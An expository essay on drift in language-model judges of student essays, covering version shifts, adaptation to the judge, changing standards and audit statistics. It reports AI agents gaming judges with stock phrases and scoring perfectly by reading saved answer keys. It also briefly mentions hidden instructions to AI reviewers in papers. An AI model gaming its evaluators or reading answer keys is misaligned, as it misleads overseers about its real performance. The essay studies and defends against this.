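Suppose a history department starts marking essays with a model judge, and a year later the average score has risen from 6.4 to 7.1 out of ten. The students may be writing better. But the company that runs the model may also have replaced it with a version that gives higher scores, or students may have learned what the judge scores highly. The department's own idea of a good essay may also have changed, which would leave the judge applying an old standard. The last three possibilities are forms of judge drift, a change in what the judge's scores mean.

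To tell them apart, the department needs anchors, which are essays that teachers marked before the judge came into use. The judge re-scores the anchors whenever its model or prompt changes, and at fixed intervals in case the provider changes the model without notice. Teachers mark a random sample of new essays each term, and every year or two they re-mark some anchors without seeing the old marks.

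| What has changed | Judge re-scores the anchors | Teachers re-mark the anchors | Judge and teachers on new essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Scores change | Marks stay the same | The gap between them changes |
| Students' writing, to suit the judge | Scores stay the same | Marks stay the same | The judge becomes more generous than the teachers |
| The department's standards | Scores stay the same | Marks change | The gap between them changes |

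Suppose the judge's average score for the anchors has risen from 6.4 to 6.7. The new model then accounts for 0.3 of the rise. If teachers who mark old and new essays together rate the new ones 0.1 higher, the students have improved by about 0.1. The remaining 0.3 probably comes from writing that suits the judge. This arithmetic assumes that the new model raises every essay's score by the same amount, which is often false.

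### When the model changes

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam scored from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs, each with an older and a newer version. In every pair, the average score shifted by 19 to 133 points, more than chance could explain. Two of the newer versions were more generous and three were harsher.

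The largest shift was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 would have seen its students' scores fall by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, even though their writing had not changed. The correlation with human marks rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53, so a school that monitored only the correlation might have thought the newer model was an improvement. Weighted kappa, which is sensitive to such shifts, fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

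Re-scoring a small set of anchor essays would have revealed this. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift required about 100. The shift varies between essays. If its standard deviation is 50 points, its average over m essays has a standard error of 50/√m, which is 11 points for 20 essays and 5 for 100. When Sunkavalli recalibrated each version on 100 human-marked essays, the false 133-point decline disappeared, leaving an error of up to about 13 points either way.

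One of the 12 models became unavailable partway through the study because its provider classed it as a legacy model. A department that needs the same judge for many years could use an open model and keep its own copy.

A shift in a judge's average score is the easiest kind to repair, but a new version of a judge can also change which items it ranks highest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models as judges of proposals for machine-learning research. When each version picked the best 30%, the newer one replaced 37%, 39% and 59% of the older one's choices. Some of this turnover was ordinary noise between runs, but the version change accounted for 12, 35 and 14 percentage points.

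The three models changed in different ways. Qwen 3.6 scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than Qwen 3.5, and recalibration could largely correct its average. Gemma 4 gave weak proposals lower scores than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher scores, so no single correction would work. An institution facing that kind of change has to re-score everything with the new model or keep the old one.

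Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, but it wrote specific comments about each one, and the number of defects it listed still helped distinguish flawed proposals from sound ones. Someone who read only its critiques would not have known that its scores had become useless. Rewording the prompt partly fixed the problem, and the same model scored code reviews normally, so anchors need to come from the task the judge will do.

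Zhang and Yang propose running a test of about 200 calls before any new version of a judge is used. The test checks whether more than half the scores are identical, then whether the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version, and then whether many works have crossed the pass mark. They chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the test gave a sensible diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

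Anchors can also misstate the size of a shift. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but 0.11 on ordinary proposals. GPT-5.5 was harsher than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on ordinary proposals. Half of these anchors were deliberately clean or flawed examples. To measure the size of a shift, a department should mostly use a random sample of ordinary essays.

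### When the work changes

Anchors can't show whether students have adapted to the judge, because the anchors date from before anyone had a reason to adapt. Such adaptation is the more familiar danger of Goodhart's law, and it doesn't require reinforcement learning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents that reviewed contracts and code. A language model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the agent's scores from a judge.

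One judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human contract reviewers and weighted certain terms heavily. The optimizer made the agent begin every explanation with stock phrases full of these terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. The suites that scored explanations had fewer than 20 cases each, so the exact percentages mean little, but the rise is too large to be noise.

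In another case, an error in the data had reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, and the optimizer deleted correct rules about tax clauses to match the faulty labels. A department's anchors could also contain mistakes, and anyone tuning a judge to match them would build those mistakes into the judge.

Wahi also tuned a judge of code quality until it exactly matched the reference scores for 12 of 15 software directories (80%). On the full set of 54, it matched only 51.9%. Wahi attributes the fall to overfitting, which is likely, since anyone who keeps the best of several prompts will overestimate how good it is. But with only 15 directories, the 95% interval around the first result runs from 52% to 96%. Engineers had also scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labeled the other 39. If the judge was tuned on the engineers' 15, it matched people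 on 12 of 15 and another model on 16 of 39, so some of the fall may come from the change from human to model labels.

One precaution is to hide some cases from the optimizer. In a suite of 100 contracts, the score rose by 11.1 points on the 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden ones, although the hidden gain amounts to just two cases. Hidden cases can show whether an agent has memorized the visible ones, but not whether it has learned to write for the judge, because stock phrases would raise its scores on hidden cases too. Only marks from someone other than the judge can show whether the agent is writing for the judge.

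Wahi also recommends "canary" cases, which no honest answer can pass. One suite included such a case by accident, because its reference answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents that scored 100% on the whole suite, including this case, turned out to have been reading saved answer keys. Without access to those files, the same agent scored 68.1%.

### People adapt too

People form theories about what a judge will score highly, though they can't try thousands of variations as an optimizer can. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On seven-point scales, those who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and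 less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). Both differences were a little over 0.4 standard deviations.

The difference was 0.30 standard deviations among 1,166 people from a representative American sample. It was 0.25 among 278 freelancers who applied for a real job on Upwork, though the researchers could not fully randomize who saw which version of the advertisement.

These participants only had to describe themselves as analytical. In a more demanding experiment, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes by how well each described them, and the ranking decided whether they could join a research pool. Four attributes were analytical, so their ranks could add up to anything from 10 (the top four places) to 26 (the bottom four). The median sum was 16 when an algorithm assessed them and 18 when a person did. This effect is small, but small effects can change who gets chosen. In another experiment, if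 an employer had selected everyone who scored above 6 on the seven-point analytical scale, 27% of participants would have qualified only under AI assessment.

The behavior seems to come from people's beliefs about what AI values. After people wrote down reasons why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, they presented themselves much as they did to a human assessor.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 images, with a bonus for each caption in the top 30%. Half learned that ChatGPT would judge their captions, and the rest that a graduate student would. Captions for ChatGPT averaged 251 characters and took 85 seconds, compared with 229 characters and 94 seconds for the human judge. Workers pasted in text for 20.1% of the captions for ChatGPT and 10.4% of those for the human judge.

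The workers clearly behaved differently when writing captions for ChatGPT to judge, but it is less clear that they did worse work. Almog and colleagues conclude that AI assessment lowers quality, because both ChatGPT and human graders gave these captions lower marks than captions of equal length written for a person. That comparison adjusts for length, but the choice of judge changed the length, and the human graders liked longer captions. Without the adjustment, the human graders rated the captions written for ChatGPT slightly higher than those written for a person, at 5.07 against 4.97 out of nine. ChatGPT rated them lower, at 6.05 against 6.32, so the workers also seem to have guessed wrong about what it would like.

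There is less evidence about students and authors. Student tutors used more of the teaching moves that automated feedback counted, and some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. The paper-rewriting experiments show what authors could gain by writing for an AI reviewer, but not how many do. None of the studies here followed students for a year while a model marked their essays.

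### Performing for the judge or sharing its values

A student is performing if she adds headings to raise the judge's score but leaves them out when writing for anyone else. Value capture happens when she comes to think essays with headings are better, and rates her friends' essays that way too.

So far, the experiments mostly suggest that people perform for an AI judge rather than adopt its values. Goergen and colleagues assessed some participants twice, at least four days apart, and changed the assessor for some of them. People who went from an AI to a human assessor described themselves as less analytical the second time. They would have had little reason to do so if they had adopted what they thought were the AI's values. The caption writers also said they would be less happy about a high score from ChatGPT than from a person (4.09 against 4.41 on a five-point scale), so its approval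 evidently meant less to them.

Neither result rules out value capture, which may take years, as it presumably did with the law school rankings. These participants dealt with the judge only once or twice, and Almog and colleagues say that the long-term effects on motivation and learning are unknown. Value capture by model judges is plausible but not yet shown.

Researchers could randomly assign students to have their work marked for a year by either the judge or teachers. Both groups would then compare pairs of essays where the judge prefers one and nearly all historians prefer the other, and say which is better, with no grade at stake. If the students marked by the judge sided with it more often, they would have absorbed its taste along with whatever else it taught them. This would be a better test than asking students what they value, which would miss application capture.

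### When the standards move

Historians may come to expect more attention to oral testimony, or lose patience with a style of argument that once impressed them. A judge with a fixed prompt would still agree with the old marks, so a department that checked it only against those marks would not notice that historians' standards had changed.

When teachers re-mark the anchor essays and the marks change, the teachers may have changed their standards, or they may just be tired or have a stricter new colleague. The department can ask them for reasons. If several teachers independently give the same reason for marking an essay down, the judge's prompt and examples probably need revising.

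Some revision is unavoidable, because people often work out what they care about by reading examples. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products with language models. They defend the teams' informal reading of outputs as a necessary practice rather than a stopgap until better metrics arrive. Some teams had evaluation results but couldn't act on them because they couldn't tell which part of the system had caused a failure. A department has much the same problem if it knows only that its judge agrees with teachers less than it used to.

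### Revising the criteria during use

Developers have started to revise rubrics automatically while a model trains. RL-XAR, for example, introduces a new set of criteria after each round of training. Other methods add criteria continuously.

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from rubrics written by people. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair from the model in training and the other from an earlier version. It turns any important differences that the rubric misses into new criteria, and removes duplicates. For example, a rubric on testing for carbon dioxide might give marks only for saying that limewater turns milky. An answer that said this and added an irrelevant fact about acids would get full marks until a new criterion penalized the padding.

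Part of the argument for adding missing criteria is mathematical. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing ones, so adding a criterion that matters lowers the limit on the error.

Compared with training on the human rubrics alone, the method raised the model's score from 61.0 to 63.2 on general questions and from 39.2 to 41.5 on expert ones. The tests used only human-written criteria, so the higher scores weren't simply credit for meeting the new ones. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark with a model judge, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. The length-adjusted rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so much of the larger gain may come from longer answers. For each question, the method also requires eight extra comparisons and gives the judge about eight more criteria to check, on top of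 the original 10 to 18.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method to train a model that writes research reports. A language model reads several reports on the same question and adds criteria that reward new strengths or penalize tricks, such as copying sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. To limit computation, the system keeps only the added criteria on which the reports' scores vary most. Average benchmark scores were up to two points higher than with fixed criteria, and the gap widened during training. But a higher training reward did not always go with better benchmark scores, so an outside check was still needed even with a revised rubric.

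Dropping criteria on which every report gets the same score makes sense in training, because they don't help the model learn which report is better. It would be a mistake in a history department. If no student consulted an archive, every essay would fail the criterion for archival research, and this may be the most important thing the department could learn.

These methods also respond only to changes in the work, not to changes in the practice. A language model proposes the new criteria after reading other models' answers, so historians' changing views don't affect the criteria unless historians write some themselves. Scores from before and after a change in criteria also aren't comparable, so a department that revises its rubric should re-score the anchors with the new version before reporting any trend.

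### Safeguards for institutions

The simplest safeguard is to give a critique and no score, as the AAAI conference did with its AI reviews. Students then have no score to raise, and administrators can't use one to rank them. Students can still write to avoid criticism, and someone may start counting the criticisms. Drift is harder to detect without scores, so a department can also have the judge score the anchors privately.

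Using several different judges makes it harder to write for any one of them. If their versions change at different times, a sudden gap between two judges' scores also shows that one of them has changed. But every judge should mark every essay, because assigning judges at random without calibrating them would make a student's mark depend heavily on luck. On Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, the harshest and most generous judges differed by 219 points out of 1,000 on average. Using several judges would also do little to protect against a style that all language models rate highly.

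Keeping a judge's criteria secret doesn't prevent people from adapting to it, because they guess what it rewards. They may then adapt to a stereotype. In a survey by Goergen and colleagues, 1,421 job applicants mostly suspected that an algorithm was assessing them, although the company had not mentioned one. Those with stronger suspicions reported changing their behavior slightly more. Writing for *Harvard Business Review*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) advise companies to disclose what their AI evaluates and to check regularly whether applicants are becoming more alike.

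Secrecy is also unfair to students, who are supposed to be learning the standards. A student who loses marks under a rule introduced after the deadline has a legitimate complaint, whereas a model in training has no obvious right to know the criteria in advance. The department could publish all its criteria with examples and keep only the anchors and audit sample private. It could also borrow the idea behind Rubric Dropout by announcing twenty criteria and grading on ten drawn at random after students hand in their essays. Students would then gain less from polishing an essay for one narrow criterion. They might still resent the lottery, so it suits practice essays better than final exams.

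Appeals find errors that a random audit would probably miss, because students know their own essays and have a reason to complain. But almost nobody appeals against a mark that is too high, and confident students are more likely to appeal, so appeals can't replace a random audit. The teacher who hears an appeal should mark the essay before seeing the judge's score.

Low stakes weaken the incentive to game the judge and limit the harm when it is wrong. Even without gaming, judges may be too inaccurate for pass-or-fail decisions. At a pass mark of 600, one harsh judge in Sunkavalli's study wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibrating it on 100 human-marked essays reduced this to 10%, but it then wrongly passed another 16%. Having a person make the final decision improves accuracy and somewhat reduces how much people change their behavior to suit the judge. In the last experiment by Goergen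 and colleagues, people still presented themselves as more analytical when an AI did the first assessment and a human made the final decision, but less so than when the AI decided alone.

Low stakes do less to prevent value capture. The couple skipped the opera to reach their step count even though no one else would reward them for walking further.

### An audit of 1,000 essays

Suppose a judge has marked 1,000 essays and passed 800 of them. The department picks 50 at random, and a historian marks them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The historian fails four of the 40 essays the judge passed and passes one of the 10 it failed.

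They disagree on 10% of the sample, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%, so the 1,000 essays could contain anywhere from 30 to 220 disagreements. Among the passes, the rate is four in 40, with an interval from 3% to 24%. Among the fails, it is one in ten, with an interval from nearly zero to 45%, so the audit provides almost no evidence about whether the judge is failing good essays. If that is the department's main worry, it should sample 25 passes and 25 fails, then weight the two disagreement rates by 800 and 200 to estimate the overall rate.

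Whether a wrong pass or a wrong fail matters more depends on the use. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a judge tests AI agents, a wrong pass may put a broken agent into service, while a wrong fail only means another attempt. For a student who needs the credit to graduate, a wrong fail is probably worse. The paper says its rubric roughly halved the wrong passes on one benchmark, but the whole difference came from three cases. If the two rubrics compared were equally good, all three cases would favor the same one a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that one is better.

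The same 50 essays give a much better estimate of the average difference between the judge's scores and the historian's. Suppose the judge's scores are on average 0.4 points higher, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error is 1.2/√50 ≈ 0.17, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.74. If the judge's average for all 1,000 essays is 6.8, the historian's would be about 6.4, plus or minus 0.34. If the department had used only the historian's 50 marks, with a standard deviation of 1.6, the margin would have been 0.45.

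A random audit often misses rare tricks. If ten of the 1,000 essays contain a phrase that fools the judge, there is a 60% chance that the sample includes none of them. The department could also audit some essays on which two judges disagree sharply, or whose wording has suddenly become popular. It should leave these out of the estimates above, because they are not a random sample.

Comparing audits from different years is even harder. If the historian disagrees with the judge on five essays one year and nine the next, the difference could easily be due to chance. To detect a rise from 10% to 18% in 80% of cases, the audit would need nearly 300 essays each year. Historians also disagree with one another, so a second historian should mark at least some of the sample. If the two historians also differ on 10% of essays, the audit provides no evidence that the judge is worse than a second historian.

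One historian spending 15 minutes on each essay would need 12.5 hours to mark the 50 essays. At the roughly $40 an hour that Almog and colleagues paid their graders, that would cost $500. Marking 200 essays would cost $2,000, and if the rate of disagreement stayed at 10%, the interval would narrow to between 6% and 15%.
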